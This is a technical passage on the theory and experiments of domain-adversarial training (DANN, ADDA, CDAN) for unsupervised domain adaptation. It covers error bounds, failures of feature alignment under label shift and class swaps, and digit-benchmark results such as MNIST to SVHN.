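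The bound also applies only loosely to real discriminators. The discriminator's error limits the divergence only if the discriminator can represent every pattern of disagreement between two label predictors. Ganin and Lempitsky suggested building it from two copies of the label predictor, followed by layers that detect whether the copies disagree, but the discriminators in their experiments were simpler. Conversely, Jiang, Shu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Transferability in Deep Learning* that the divergence becomes meaningless if the family of classifiers is too large. A flexible enough network can separate almost any two finite sets of images, however similar the domains are.

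### How well the distance predicts errors

An earlier experiment, from 2006, shows why a method has to reduce both terms. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, trained a program to label words as nouns, verbs and so on in financial news, and tested it on biomedical abstracts. They compared three sets of features. One was the original set of about 3 million yes-or-no features. Another consisted of 200 random combinations of these. The third came from structural correspondence learning, a method that relates the vocabularies of the two domains through features common in both. The discriminator errors below follow from the reported distances:

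| Features | Training loss on news | Proxy distance | Discriminator error | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.003 | 1.796 | 5% | 25.3% |
| Random combinations | 0.254 | 0.223 | 44% | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence | 0.070 | 0.211 | 45% | 21.6% |

The random combinations made the domains almost as hard to tell apart as structural correspondence learning did, but they also lost much of the information needed to label the words, and the error on biomedical text more than doubled. Ben-David and colleagues proposed learning features that directly minimise a combination of training error and domain distance, which is what DANN does.

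But a smaller distance does not always mean a smaller error. Ganin and colleagues tested DANN on Amazon reviews, training it to recognise positive reviews of one type of product and testing it on another. DANN reduced the proxy distance, but its accuracy averaged 76.3% across 12 pairs of product types, against 76.1% for an ordinary network. They also tried features from a denoising autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct reviews from damaged copies. These features made the domains easier to tell apart, yet the ordinary network's accuracy rose to 80.3%. Training DANN on these features reduced the distance again and raised the accuracy to 81.3%.

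The autoencoder result does not strictly contradict the theory, although Ganin and colleagues wrote that it seems to. The theory only sets an upper bound on the target error, and the actual error may be far lower. Still, the distance is only a rough guide to accuracy.

### ADDA: separate extractors and flipped labels

DANN sends the images of both domains through the same extractor. In *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (ADDA), Tzeng and colleagues (2017) proposed a variant with a separate extractor for each domain. They argued that sharing an extractor can make training difficult, and that separate extractors can better handle differences in low-level features.

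ADDA therefore trains in stages. It first trains an extractor and a classifier on labelled source images. It then freezes the extractor and makes a trainable copy for the target domain. The discriminator learns to tell the frozen extractor's source features from the copy's target features, while the copy learns to produce target features that the discriminator classifies as source features. ADDA classifies target images with the adapted copy followed by the original source classifier.

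Starting from a copy is important because the target extractor never receives labels. Tzeng and colleagues warn that without careful initialisation it may quickly learn a degenerate solution. For example, it could produce features that look like source features but have nothing to do with the digit in the image. DANN's shared extractor is partly protected because it must keep classifying source images correctly. ADDA's adversarial stage has no such requirement, so only the starting point helps keep target 3s near source 3s.

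ADDA also replaces gradient reversal with flipped domain labels. Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a target image came from the source. For that image, gradient reversal trains the extractor to minimise log(1 − D), while ADDA trains it to minimise −log D, which would be the discriminator's loss if the correct label were "source". Both losses push D upwards, but the gradient with respect to the discriminator's raw score, before conversion to a probability, has size D under reversal and 1 − D with flipped labels.

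Early in training, the discriminator may separate the domains easily and give a target image a D of 0.01. The gradient is then 0.01 under reversal and 0.99 with flipped labels, about a hundred times stronger. The two gradients become equal when D reaches 0.5. Flipped labels can therefore keep the extractor learning when reversal would give it almost no signal. Tzeng and colleagues add that the flipped-label loss suits a fixed source distribution. If both distributions changed during training, the discriminator could swap its predictions, and training would oscillate.

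It is unclear how much the flipped labels contribute. Ganin and Lempitsky had already tried them in 2014 with a shared extractor and found no significant improvement. ADDA differs from DANN in both its extractors and its loss, so comparing the two methods cannot show which change made the difference.

### What information reaches the discriminator

During training, DANN's discriminator receives each image's features and domain label but no class labels, so it cannot detect the mismatched classes that Hoffman and colleagues warned about. Suppose both domains contain equal numbers of 3s and 8s, and the extractor gives target 3s the features of source 8s and target 8s the features of source 3s. The discriminator can then do no better than chance, yet a label predictor that is perfect on the source gets every target digit wrong. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation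 with classical shadows* (2026) notes that matching only the overall distributions can be insufficient when the data form several separate clusters, as data with several classes often do.

*Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2017) tries to prevent such swaps by also giving the discriminator the label predictor's class probabilities. Its method, CDAN, multiplies every feature by every class probability, so 100 features and 10 classes produce 1,000 inputs. The probabilities are still only predictions, so if the label predictor mistakes a target image of a 3 for an 8, the discriminator receives it as an 8.

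*Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves that CDAN has no advantage over DANN if the discriminator has unlimited capacity and both domains share a label predictor. The label predictor computes its probabilities from the features, so an unlimited discriminator could compute them too. Real discriminators have limited capacity, so receiving the probabilities as extra inputs can help. In Kaloga and Kodrasi's tests of adaptation between English speech collections, CDAN improved average performance by 2.1 points, while DANN lowered it by 0.1.

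Features can still contain information about the domain even when the discriminator fails to identify it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used gradient reversal to remove signs of an author's race from the features of tweets. The race labels in the data set had been inferred partly from the wording of the tweets. By the end of training, the adversarial classifier was 49.0% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. They then froze the features and trained a new classifier of the same design, which reached 56.0%. Such a classifier had reached 64.5% on features trained without the adversary, so adversarial training had removed some of the information but not all. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar pattern.

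Ganin and Lempitsky found that adaptation tended to succeed when the source error was low and the discriminator's error was high, which offers a way to check DANN without target labels. Given Elazar and Goldberg's result, it would be safer to measure the discriminator error by training a new discriminator on the finished features.

The discriminator also receives only the extractor's features, not the pixels, so if the extractor discards colour, the discriminator cannot use colour to tell the domains apart. This is harmless when colour is irrelevant to the label, as it is for digits. But the extractor can also make the domains match by discarding details needed to classify target images, because the label loss only encourages it to keep details that help classify source images. For instance, an extractor trained on printed house numbers may not need to detect whether the top of a 4 is open,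 though this could help distinguish a handwritten 4 from a 9.

These limits bear on the argument by Hoffman and colleagues that aligning higher layers can miss low-level variation. In DANN, the label predictor uses the same features as the discriminator, so a change in the pixels can cause a wrong label only by changing those features. If the two feature distributions matched exactly, the features of every target image would fall among those of source images, and any extra errors would come from target images whose features fell among those of the wrong class. So if a pixel-level shift still causes errors after training, the alignment is incomplete or has mismatched the classes. Aligning a late layer also affects the early ones, because the reversed gradient runs back to the filters that detect edges and colours. Experiments are needed to show whether it changes those filters enough.

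## What the mathematics guarantees and where the guarantee ends

Domain-adversarial training can bring the source error and the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound on target error to zero while the classifier still misclassifies every target image, because the bound's remaining term, the best joint error, may rise at the same time. The best joint error is the lowest total of source and target error that any one classifier can reach.

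### Perfect alignment and a useless classifier

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, built an example in which each input is a single number:

| Domain | Inputs, all equally likely | Label 1 | Label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −1 to 0 | above −1/2 | −1/2 and below |
| Target | 1 to 2 | below 3/2 | 3/2 and above |

The rule that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere classifies both domains perfectly, so the best joint error is 0.

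Now let the extractor add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. The features of both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so no discriminator can do better than guess. But the labels run in opposite directions. A source input of −0.2 has the label 1 and becomes 0.8, while a target input of 1.8 has the label 0 and also becomes 0.8. Any answer at 0.8 is right in one domain and wrong in the other. The same is true at every other feature value, so every classifier satisfies

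source error + target error = 1

A classifier that makes no mistakes on the source gets the whole target wrong.

This does not contradict the bound. Take H to be the family of rules that answer 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it. On the original inputs, two such rules can disagree on the entire source and agree on the entire target, so the divergence has its maximum value of 2. With a perfect source classifier, the bound before and after alignment is:

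| | Source error | ½ · divergence | Best joint error | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Aligned features | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Alignment has lowered the divergence from 1 to 0 but raised the best joint error from 0 to 1. The bound is 100% in both rows, so it guarantees nothing in either. After alignment, however, someone watching the training would see only the source error and the divergence, and both would look ideal.

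Another extractor would have worked. The function 1.5 − |x − 0.5| maps source inputs as before but maps a target input x to 2 − x, which reverses the order of the target inputs. The features of both domains again fill the interval from 0 to 1, and label 1 now lies above 1/2 in both, so the target error is 0. The two extractors score the same on the training objective.

### When class frequencies differ

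In Zhao and colleagues' example, the two classes are equally common in both domains. If class frequencies differ between the domains, perfect alignment makes some errors unavoidable. Zhao and colleagues proved that, for two classes,

source error + target error ≥ ½ · (d_labels − d_features)²

whenever d_labels is at least as large as d_features. Here d_labels is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the class frequencies of the two domains, and d_features is the same distance between their feature distributions. To compute the distance between distributions p and q, take their average m and calculate

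d² = ½ · Σ p · log₂(p/m) + ½ · Σ q · log₂(q/m)

This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

The proof follows a chain from the true source labels to the predicted source labels, then to the predicted target labels, and finally to the true target labels. The distance between true and predicted label frequencies within a domain is at most the square root of the error there. The two sets of predictions can be no further apart than the features that produced them. Adding the links gives

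d_labels ≤ √(source error) + d_features + √(target error)

and the bound follows by rearranging and squaring.

Suppose the classes are split 50/50 in the source and 90/10 in the target, so the average split is 70/30. The source sum is 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.3), or about 0.126, and the target sum is about 0.168. Their average, d², is about 0.147. If the features are perfectly aligned, d_features is 0, so the source and target errors must add up to at least half of 0.147, or about 7%.

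The true minimum in this case is much higher. When the features match perfectly, the classifier predicts each class at the same rate in both domains. If it is perfect on the source, it assigns half of the target images to the common class. But 90% of them belong there, so it misclassifies at least 40% of the target images. More generally, the source and target errors add up to at least the share of labels that would have to change for the class frequencies to match across the two domains. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight. In their one-dimensional example, the bound is 0, while the errors add up to 1.

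For SVHN and MNIST, that share is about one in seven, so perfectly aligning their features would force a combined error of at least about 14%, whatever the network. A method can do better only if it leaves the features partly unaligned or corrects for the class frequencies.

Changing the architecture does not remove the problem. Zhao and colleagues proved the same bound for methods that, like ADDA, use a separate extractor for each domain and share the classifier. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes et al., 2020) extends the bound to any number of classes and to CDAN, whose discriminator also receives the predicted class probabilities.

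Siry, Hémadou and colleagues (2021), in *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation*, isolated the effect of class frequencies by using two versions of MNIST that differed only in those frequencies, with no pixel-level shift. Each digit made up 10% of the source and between 5% and 20% of the target. A network without adaptation classified 99% of the target correctly, while DANN classified only 67% correctly. Frequencies in that range can force a combined source and target error of at most 30%, so they can explain most, but not all, of DANN's 33% target error.

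### Information that the extractor discards

Johansson and colleagues gave an example in which the extractor chooses what to keep. The inputs are points in a square, with both coordinates running from −1 to 1. Source points fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters evenly, and target points fill the other two. In both domains, points in the upper half have the label 1 and points in the lower half have the label 0. The extractor keeps one coordinate and drops the other. The printed version mixes up the two coordinates, but working through the example gives:

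| Coordinate kept | Do the feature distributions match? | Rule that is perfect on the source | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Yes | 1 if positive | 0% |
| Horizontal | Yes | 1 if negative | 100% |

Classifying by the horizontal coordinate works on the source because every source point on the left is in the upper half. Every target point on the left is in the lower half, so the same rule is always wrong there.

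In this problem, one feature has the same distribution in both domains and predicts the label perfectly in both, a condition that Johansson and colleagues call strong. But the learner cannot tell this feature from the misleading one.

The same thing could happen with images. Suppose every 3 is red and every 8 is green in the source, and the colours are swapped in the target. An extractor that keeps only colour aligns the domains and classifies the source perfectly, but gets every target digit wrong. Translating the target images to look like the source leaves the same ambiguity. Swapping red and green makes the target match the source, but so does keeping the colours and redrawing each 3 as an 8 and each 8 as a 3.

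Siry and colleagues built a real data set with two such cues by turning one of ten pixels grey in the upper-left corner of CIFAR-10 photographs. The task was to name the grey pixel's position. In the source, the position matched the class of the photographed object, so either cue gave the right answer. In the target, the two were unrelated. A network trained from scratch relied mostly on the pixel and reached 95% accuracy on the target, or 99% with DANN. A network pretrained on ImageNet did worse, presumably because it already had features for recognising objects. Pretraining usually helps with adaptation, so this artificial case shows that a preference built into a network can help with one shift and hurt with another.

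Discarding information can also undermine the assumption of covariate shift. The classifier receives features rather than images, so an unchanged P(Y | X) is not enough, and P(Y | features) has to be the same in both domains too. For a feature value z, that probability is an average:

P(Y | z) = average of P(Y | x) over all inputs x that the extractor turns into z

The probability of a label given the features is an average of P(Y | x) over the inputs with those features, weighted by how common each input is in the domain. This average can differ between domains even if P(Y | x) never does. For example, suppose an extractor ignores whether the top of a digit is open, and so gives some 4s and 9s the same features. If 4s make up 90% of the source images with those features but only 10% of the target images with them, the probability of a 4 given those features falls from 0.9 to 0.1, even though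 no image's label has changed.

Zhao and colleagues proved a second upper bound, which replaces the best joint error with the difference between the two domains' labelling rules. This difference is zero under covariate shift. For the bound to guarantee that alignment is safe, however, the features must satisfy covariate shift as well as the images.

Johansson and colleagues point out that covariate shift is certain to carry over to the features only if the extractor is invertible, meaning it never gives two different inputs the same features. But an invertible extractor keeps all the information in its input, including whatever separates the domains, so it cannot make two domains overlap if they did not overlap before. As a compromise, they suggest training the extractor so that another network can roughly reconstruct the image from the features. *Domain Separation Networks* had already used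 a reconstruction loss of this kind.

In practice, mismatched classes may be a bigger problem than lost information. Johansson and colleagues trained DANN with all ten MNIST digits in the source and fewer in the target. The more digits they removed from the target, the lower DANN's accuracy there. When they froze DANN's features and trained a new classifier on them with target labels, that classifier did almost as well as a network trained on the target from the start. The features still separated the target digits, but the classifier trained on the source assigned many of them to the wrong class.

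### Extractors that can align anything

*A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2018) showed that alignment guarantees little when the extractor can compute any function and no image occurs in both domains. This is the normal situation for images. As Siry and colleagues note, no picture belongs to both SVHN and MNIST, so P(Y | X) in one data set does not constrain P(Y | X) in the other.

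With two classes, A and B, the construction goes as follows:

- The extractor turns every source image of class A into the feature 1 and every source image of class B into the feature 0, so the source error is zero.
- It then picks any set of target images that is as large a share of the target as class A is of the source, and turns those into 1.
- It turns the remaining target images into 0.

The features now have the same distribution in both domains, whichever target images the extractor picked. If both domains are split 50/50, the extractor could have picked exactly the images of class B, which would give a target error of 100%. If both are split 60/40, it cannot swap the classes completely, but the worst choice still gives an error of 80%.

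Shu and colleagues also proved that requiring alignment does not necessarily tighten the original bound. Two networks that align the features perfectly can give the same label to every source image but different labels to every target image, so the divergence over these networks is still 2.

Domain-adversarial training works on many pairs of data sets, so real networks must differ from this idealised one in some important way. Shu and colleagues suggest that limited capacity and gradient-based training provide the restraint that the idealised network lacks, but they describe the theory as an open problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, presents the underlying limit as an impossibility result: making the distributions look alike cannot supply labels where the source has no information.

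### Ten digits and 3,628,800 pairings

None of these arguments depends on pixels. To see what they imply for a pure pixel-level shift, suppose the source contains white digits on black and the target contains the same kind of digits with the brightness inverted, so that a pixel value of x becomes 1 − x. Suppose also that all ten classes are equally common in both domains. The count that follows is this report's own illustration, not a published result.

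A flexible extractor can give the target 0s the features of any of the ten source classes, the target 1s the features of any of the remaining nine, and so on. That makes

10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 10! = 3,628,800

ways of pairing target classes with source classes. Every pairing aligns the features perfectly and leaves the source error at zero, so the DANN objective cannot favour one over another. Only one pairing gets all ten digits right, and 1,334,961 of them get every digit wrong. A pairing chosen at random gets one class in ten right on average, which is no better than guessing.

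If DANN finds the right pairing, it must be because of the network's inductive bias, the tendency of its architecture, starting weights and training procedure to produce some functions rather than others. The right pairing only requires the network to invert the brightness of every image, while a wrong one requires it to recognise the target 3s well enough to send them consistently to the 8s. Gradient training may well find the simpler solution more easily, but none of the theorems above guarantees this.

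There would still be 10! ways to match the classes if the target digits were upside down or came from another script. The count therefore supports one of the two reasons Hoffman and colleagues gave for the failure of feature alignment, that matching the overall distributions need not match the classes, but it does not support the idea that low-level shifts are especially hard to align. Translating the images allows the same 10! matchings, because a flexible translator could redraw every upside-down 3 as an ordinary 8. Requiring the translation to be reversible would not prevent this, since a swap of classes can be undone.

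Siry and colleagues tried almost exactly this shift, from MNIST to MNIST with inverted colours. They used a network without pretraining, once with batch normalization and once without it:

| Network | Target accuracy, no adaptation | Target accuracy, DANN |
|---|---|---|
| With batch normalization | 50% | 95% |
| Without batch normalization | 5% | 4% |

DANN worked only when the network used batch normalization, and some arithmetic suggests why. A filter with weights w that outputs Σwx for the original image outputs Σw − Σwx for the inverted one, so inversion reverses the sign and adds a constant. Batch normalization removes the constant if it uses the target's own mean, but the sign stays reversed. This makes the problem easier without solving it, which is consistent with the 50% accuracy before adaptation. The network without batch normalization scored below the 10% expected from guessing,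 so it must have consistently put many target digits in the wrong classes, and adversarial training did not correct this.

Siry and colleagues also measured how well target images matched the right classes before any alignment. They trained a network on the source alone, then classified each target image by a vote among the 50 source images with the most similar features. They compared randomly initialised networks with networks pretrained on ImageNet:

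| Source → target | Starting weights | Nearest-neighbour accuracy before alignment | DANN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN → MNIST | Random | 56% | 71% |
| SVHN → MNIST | Pretrained | 84% | 88% |
| MNIST → MNIST-M | Random | 13% | 63% |
| MNIST → MNIST-M | Pretrained | 56% | 99% |
| MNIST → SVHN | Random | 6% | 10% |
| MNIST → SVHN | Pretrained | 23% | 15% |

On each pair, the network whose features started closer to the right classes also did better with DANN. But DANN still reached 63% on MNIST-M with random weights, where the initial features were barely better than guessing. MNIST-M is also the purest low-level shift of the three, and it shows the largest gains, which is hard to reconcile with the view that low-level shifts make feature alignment fail.

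### Overlap instead of equality

One response to the counterexamples is to ask for less than perfect alignment. Johansson and colleagues argue that the source only has to cover the target. If every kind of target image also occurs in the source with some minimum frequency, and the labelling rule is the same, then enough source data determine the target labels. The two distributions can still differ. Their bound has the form

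target error ≤ weighted source error + lack of overlap + information loss

The weights correct for how common each kind of image is. The lack-of-overlap term counts only regions where the source has little data and the target has more. In the example where the classes are split 50/50 in the source and 90/10 in the target, this term can be zero if the images within each class have the same distribution in both domains. Each source image of the common class then gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each source image of the rare class gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The 40% of errors that perfect alignment would cause are no longer inevitable.

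The information loss measures how much more the discarded information matters for the target than for the source. It is zero for an invertible extractor, but otherwise computing it requires target labels. This limits how useful the bound is for pixel-level shifts. MNIST contains no colour images, so it has no overlap with MNIST-M until an extractor discards the colour, and the bound then depends on an information loss that is unknown without target labels.

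Johansson and colleagues see encouraging evidence for this pair. Accuracy on MNIST-M is more than 55% with source-only training and more than 80% with adaptation, which suggests that some shared representation predicts the labels well in both domains. But their example with the square shows that training may not find such a representation even when one exists.

### Generalized label shift

Tachet des Combes and colleagues proposed matching each class separately and letting the class frequencies differ. They call their assumption **generalized label shift**. It requires that for every class y, the features Z satisfy

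P_source(Z | Y = y) = P_target(Z | Y = y)

Ordinary label shift requires the images in each class to have the same distribution in both domains, so a change of colour violates it. Generalized label shift requires this only of the features, so the images themselves can look different. Tachet des Combes and colleagues give the example of an extractor that finds a digit's outline, which may look much the same in MNIST and USPS.

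If the assumption holds, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the highest source error on any class. For example, if a classifier misclassifies at most 5% of each source class, the two errors add up to at most 10%.

The assumption also changes what the discriminator should compare. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, proved that when class frequencies differ between domains, no extractor can match both the overall feature distributions and the distribution of every class, unless some class's feature distribution is a combination of the others. If every class matches, the overall distributions differ because they mix the same classes in different proportions. Apart from that exception, a DANN that fully achieved its objective under label shift would therefore misalign some classes.

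Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore weight each source image by

w_y = P_target(Y = y) / P_source(Y = y)

and align the target with the weighted source. The target frequencies are unknown, but the classifier's own mistakes make it possible to estimate the weights. Suppose a source split 50/50 and a classifier that gets 90% of each class right. It assigns 82% of the target images to class A. Under generalized label shift it makes the same kinds of mistakes on the target, so

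0.45 · w_A + 0.05 · w_B = 0.82

0.05 · w_A + 0.45 · w_B = 0.18

The coefficients are the shares of source images with each combination of true and predicted class. The solution is w_A = 1.8 and w_B = 0.2, so the target is split 90/10.

Adding the weights to DANN raised average accuracy between MNIST and USPS from 93.2% to 94.9%. The gain was much larger when Tachet des Combes and colleagues made the classes unequal by keeping only 30% of the source images for half of the digits. DANN then reached 83.2%, and estimated weights added 9.3 points. With the true weights, weighting only the discriminator's loss gave 94.4%, while weighting only the classification loss gave 84.5%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from matching the wrong class proportions. All these figures are the best accuracy reached at any point in training. Identifying that point requires target labels, but every method had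 the same advantage.

Weighting does not prevent swapped classes. With ten equally common digits, all the weights are 1, and all 3,628,800 pairings of source and target classes align the features equally well. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that weighted alignment implies generalized label shift if the feature space divides into regions, one per class, that are the same in both domains. That condition already requires the target 3s to be in the same region as the source 3s. They also warn that the estimated weights need not converge to the true ones. Once the source error is zero and the features are aligned, the estimate stops changing, even if it is wrong.

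Later work has extended the assumption but has not removed this difficulty. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) still treats identifiability (whether the available data determine the answer at all) as a crucial issue when both the class frequencies and the images within each class change. *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026) derives a similar bound for domains that share only some classes.

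### Restricting the possible solutions

A more direct remedy is to limit what the extractor can do. Suppose that, for the inverted digits, it can only replace each pixel value x with ax + b, using the same a and b for every image. Only a = −1 and b = 1 make the target match the source, so just one of the 3,628,800 pairings remains possible. The same restriction would be useless for turning house numbers into handwriting.

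*Robust Domain Adaptation* states this trade-off as a general result. When an extractor supports a wider range of classifiers, the best joint error stays the same or falls, but the divergence stays the same or rises. Restricting the extractor brings the domains closer together but risks leaving no classifier that works on both.

The restriction has to suit the shift. Siry and colleagues adapted a network from MNIST to digits that they had randomly moved, resized and rotated. One version of the network averaged each feature over the whole image, which makes a digit's exact position matter less. DANN raised that version's accuracy from 80% to 95%, but it lowered the accuracy of the version without averaging from 51% to 48%.

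Shu and colleagues instead restrict the classifier by adding a penalty for class boundaries that run through dense groups of target images, on the assumption that each group belongs to a single class. This helps rule out solutions that split a class, such as the worst case with a 60/40 split. But if whole classes trade places, the boundaries still run between the groups, so the penalty does not rule out the swap.

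Recent theoretical work has tried to identify which assumptions are enough for adaptation to succeed. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) starts from the premise that adaptation is impossible without assumptions. It relaxes the label shift assumption by letting the images within a class change in ways that a chosen family of functions can describe. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses several labelled source domains. If the differences between domains have only a few degrees of freedom, comparing the sources can reveal what varies, and the paper proves that under its assumptions the target's joint distribution of inputs and labels can then be recovered. For instance, labelled digits at several brightness levels would show that brightness varies while each shape still represents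 the same digit.

In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) measure the difficulty of adaptation by how uncertain the target labels remain after the learner has used all its data and prior knowledge. By this measure, a target farther from the source can be easier to adapt to. In one of their examples, the inputs lie on a circle, the true boundary is a straight line through its centre, and the source is one quarter of the circle. If the target is the opposite quarter, the best learner makes no errors, because points directly opposite each other always have opposite labels. If the target is a neighbouring quarter, the best possible average error is 12.5%.

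In another example, the domains do not overlap, but the learner knows that the boundary passes through the origin and the middle of the target. The unlabelled target data fix the slope of the boundary, and a single labelled source point away from the origin determines which class is on which side. The best learner makes no errors, even though the divergence is large enough to make the problem look hopeless.

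For the same inverted digits, the measure takes very different values depending on what the learner knows. If the learner considers every pairing equally likely, each target image could be any of the ten digits. The uncertainty is then log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and Dong and colleagues' lower bound implies an error of at least 73%, though the actual minimum error is 90%. If the learner knows that the only change is an inversion of brightness, the uncertainty is zero, and it can invert the images back.

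## Digit experiments: where adversarial alignment helped and where it did not

Theory does not settle whether domain-adversarial training will match each target class to the right source class, so researchers have to test it. Most early experiments used digits. The results below date mainly from 2015 to 2019 and come from small networks. Later methods have achieved better results, but these are still useful evidence of which shifts feature alignment can handle.

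### Three pairs on which DANN helped

Ganin and colleagues compared DANN with a source-only and a target-trained network on several pairs of data sets. On three digit pairs it clearly helped:

| Source → target | Source-only | DANN | Target-trained | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% | 56% |
| Synthetic numbers → SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% | 80% |
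| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% | 43% |

The last column follows from the accuracies. For MNIST-M the paper itself gives 52.9%, which does not match its own figures.

Ganin and colleagues generated about 500,000 images of synthetic numbers from Windows fonts. They set the variation in position, orientation, colours and blur by hand to imitate SVHN, and the biggest remaining difference was SVHN's cluttered backgrounds. The imitation was close enough that the source-only network scored just 5.5 points below the target-trained one. DANN closed 80% of that gap, a gain of about 4 points, compared with 24 on MNIST-M and 19 on SVHN to MNIST.

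Ganin and colleagues also tried subspace alignment, an older method that applies a linear transformation to a trained network's features without changing the network. They chose its main setting by accuracy on the target test set, which should have inflated its results. It still raised accuracy by less than 5 points on MNIST-M and on SVHN to MNIST, and lowered it slightly on the synthetic numbers. DANN's larger gains probably depended on retraining the feature extractor.

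Ganin and colleagues did not use target labels to tune DANN in their digit experiments. They did not search for the best settings, and they chose the learning-rate schedule for its results on the source domain. Their figures are therefore probably closer than many later ones to what a user without target labels would get.

### What MNIST-M implies for the claim

DANN closed more than half of the accuracy gap between training on source data alone and training on labeled target data when adapting from MNIST to MNIST-M, which differ only in their pixels. It closed a smaller share from SVHN to MNIST, where digit shapes and class frequencies also differ. If low-level shifts were the problem, DANN should have performed poorly on MNIST-M.

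The 19-point gap between DANN and the target-trained network nearly disappeared when Shu and colleagues ran their own version of DANN on the same pair with a different network, reaching 94.6%. Their network has nine convolutional layers, and the discriminator receives features from after the sixth, so the alignment did not take place right next to the pixels. This result weakens a possible argument for the claim by Hoffman and colleagues, that the gap remained because alignment removes only part of a pixel-level shift.

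Shu and colleagues first applied instance normalization, itself a simple pixel change that rescales each image's colour channels to a standard mean and spread. On its own, this raised source-only accuracy on MNIST-M only from 58.5% to 59.9%. Adding DANN raised it by another 35 points. The two steps may work better together than apart, but most of the improvement required feature alignment.

DANN gained most on MNIST-M here, as it did in Siry and colleagues' experiments, but feature alignment may still fail on some other low-level shift.

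### The failure from MNIST to SVHN

DANN failed when Ganin and colleagues reversed the last pair, with MNIST as the source and SVHN as the target. The source-only network got about 25% right, and DANN did no better. Always answering "1" would score about 19% if the test images had the same class frequencies as SVHN's training set. Ganin and colleagues presented this as a failure of their method and wrote that they knew of no unsupervised method that could make this adaptation.

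They attributed the asymmetry to SVHN's variety. A network that learns to read house numbers has to ignore most differences in colour, lighting and background, so it can give a plain white-on-black digit much the same features as a house number. MNIST digits all have black backgrounds, so a network trained on them never needs to learn to ignore these differences. When it processes a house number, the colours and clutter can produce features unlike those of any MNIST digit.

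Ganin and colleagues based this on two-dimensional plots of the features. The MNIST-trained network kept the two domains well apart, while the SVHN-trained network mixed them much more, even before adaptation. They thought this "probably explains" why DANN worked in only one direction. Shu and colleagues similarly attributed the difficulty to MNIST's lower intrinsic dimensionality, meaning that its images vary in fewer independent ways.

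This account fits Johansson and colleagues' theory, in which the source has to cover the target. SVHN comes closer to covering MNIST than MNIST does to covering SVHN. The divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, for a given set of features, is the same in both directions, and so is the mismatch in class frequencies, so neither can explain the asymmetry.

Variety cannot be the whole explanation, because DANN adapted well to MNIST-M, which also has colourful backgrounds that an MNIST-trained network never learned to ignore. SVHN adds printed fonts, neighbouring digits and unequal class frequencies, but the experiment does not show which of these made the difference.

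The experiments by Shu and colleagues raise a bigger problem, because in them the asymmetry is reversed:

| Source → target | Ganin and colleagues: source-only | DANN | Shu and colleagues: source-only | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 59.9% | 94.6% |
| Synthetic numbers → SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 88.6% | 90.1% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 82.4% | 68.3% |
| MNIST → SVHN | about 25% | no gain | 40.9% | 60.6% |

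In their runs, DANN gained 20 points when adapting from MNIST to SVHN and lost 14 points in the reverse direction. The data sets were the same, so the data alone do not determine which direction fails.

Shu and colleagues' version of DANN uses a deeper network than Ganin and colleagues' version, along with normalized images. It also uses flipped domain labels instead of gradient reversal, which may have helped early in training from MNIST to SVHN, when the discriminator can easily separate the domains. Its listed weight on the domain loss for these pairs is 0.01, while Ganin and colleagues' weight rises to nearly 1.

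Normalization probably helped DANN adapt from MNIST to SVHN. It raised source-only accuracy from 27.9% to 40.9%, so more target digits were near the right class before alignment, and Siry and colleagues found that DANN did better under that condition. But normalization also raised source-only accuracy in the SVHN-to-MNIST direction, from 77.0% to 82.4%, and it is unclear why DANN hurt accuracy there.

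### ADDA and a method that generates images

Tzeng and colleagues tested ADDA, which uses a separate extractor for each domain, on three pairs. They compared it with gradient reversal (DANN), with domain confusion, which trains the extractor until the discriminator gives both domains a probability of one half, and with CoGAN, which generates images:

| Method | MNIST → USPS | USPS → MNIST | SVHN → MNIST |
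|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 75.2% | 57.1% | 60.1% |
| Gradient reversal | 77.1% | 73.0% | 73.9% |
| Domain confusion | 79.1% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| CoGAN | 91.2% | 89.1% | did not converge |
| ADDA | 89.4% | 90.1% | 76.0% |

ADDA improved on the source-only network's accuracy by 14 points from MNIST to USPS, 33 from USPS to MNIST and 16 from SVHN to MNIST. USPS and MNIST are both sets of greyscale handwritten digits and look much alike. The source-only network did badly from USPS to MNIST, perhaps partly because it had little training data. Tzeng and colleagues used only 2,000 MNIST images and 1,800 USPS images for the two USPS pairs, but the full training sets for SVHN to MNIST.

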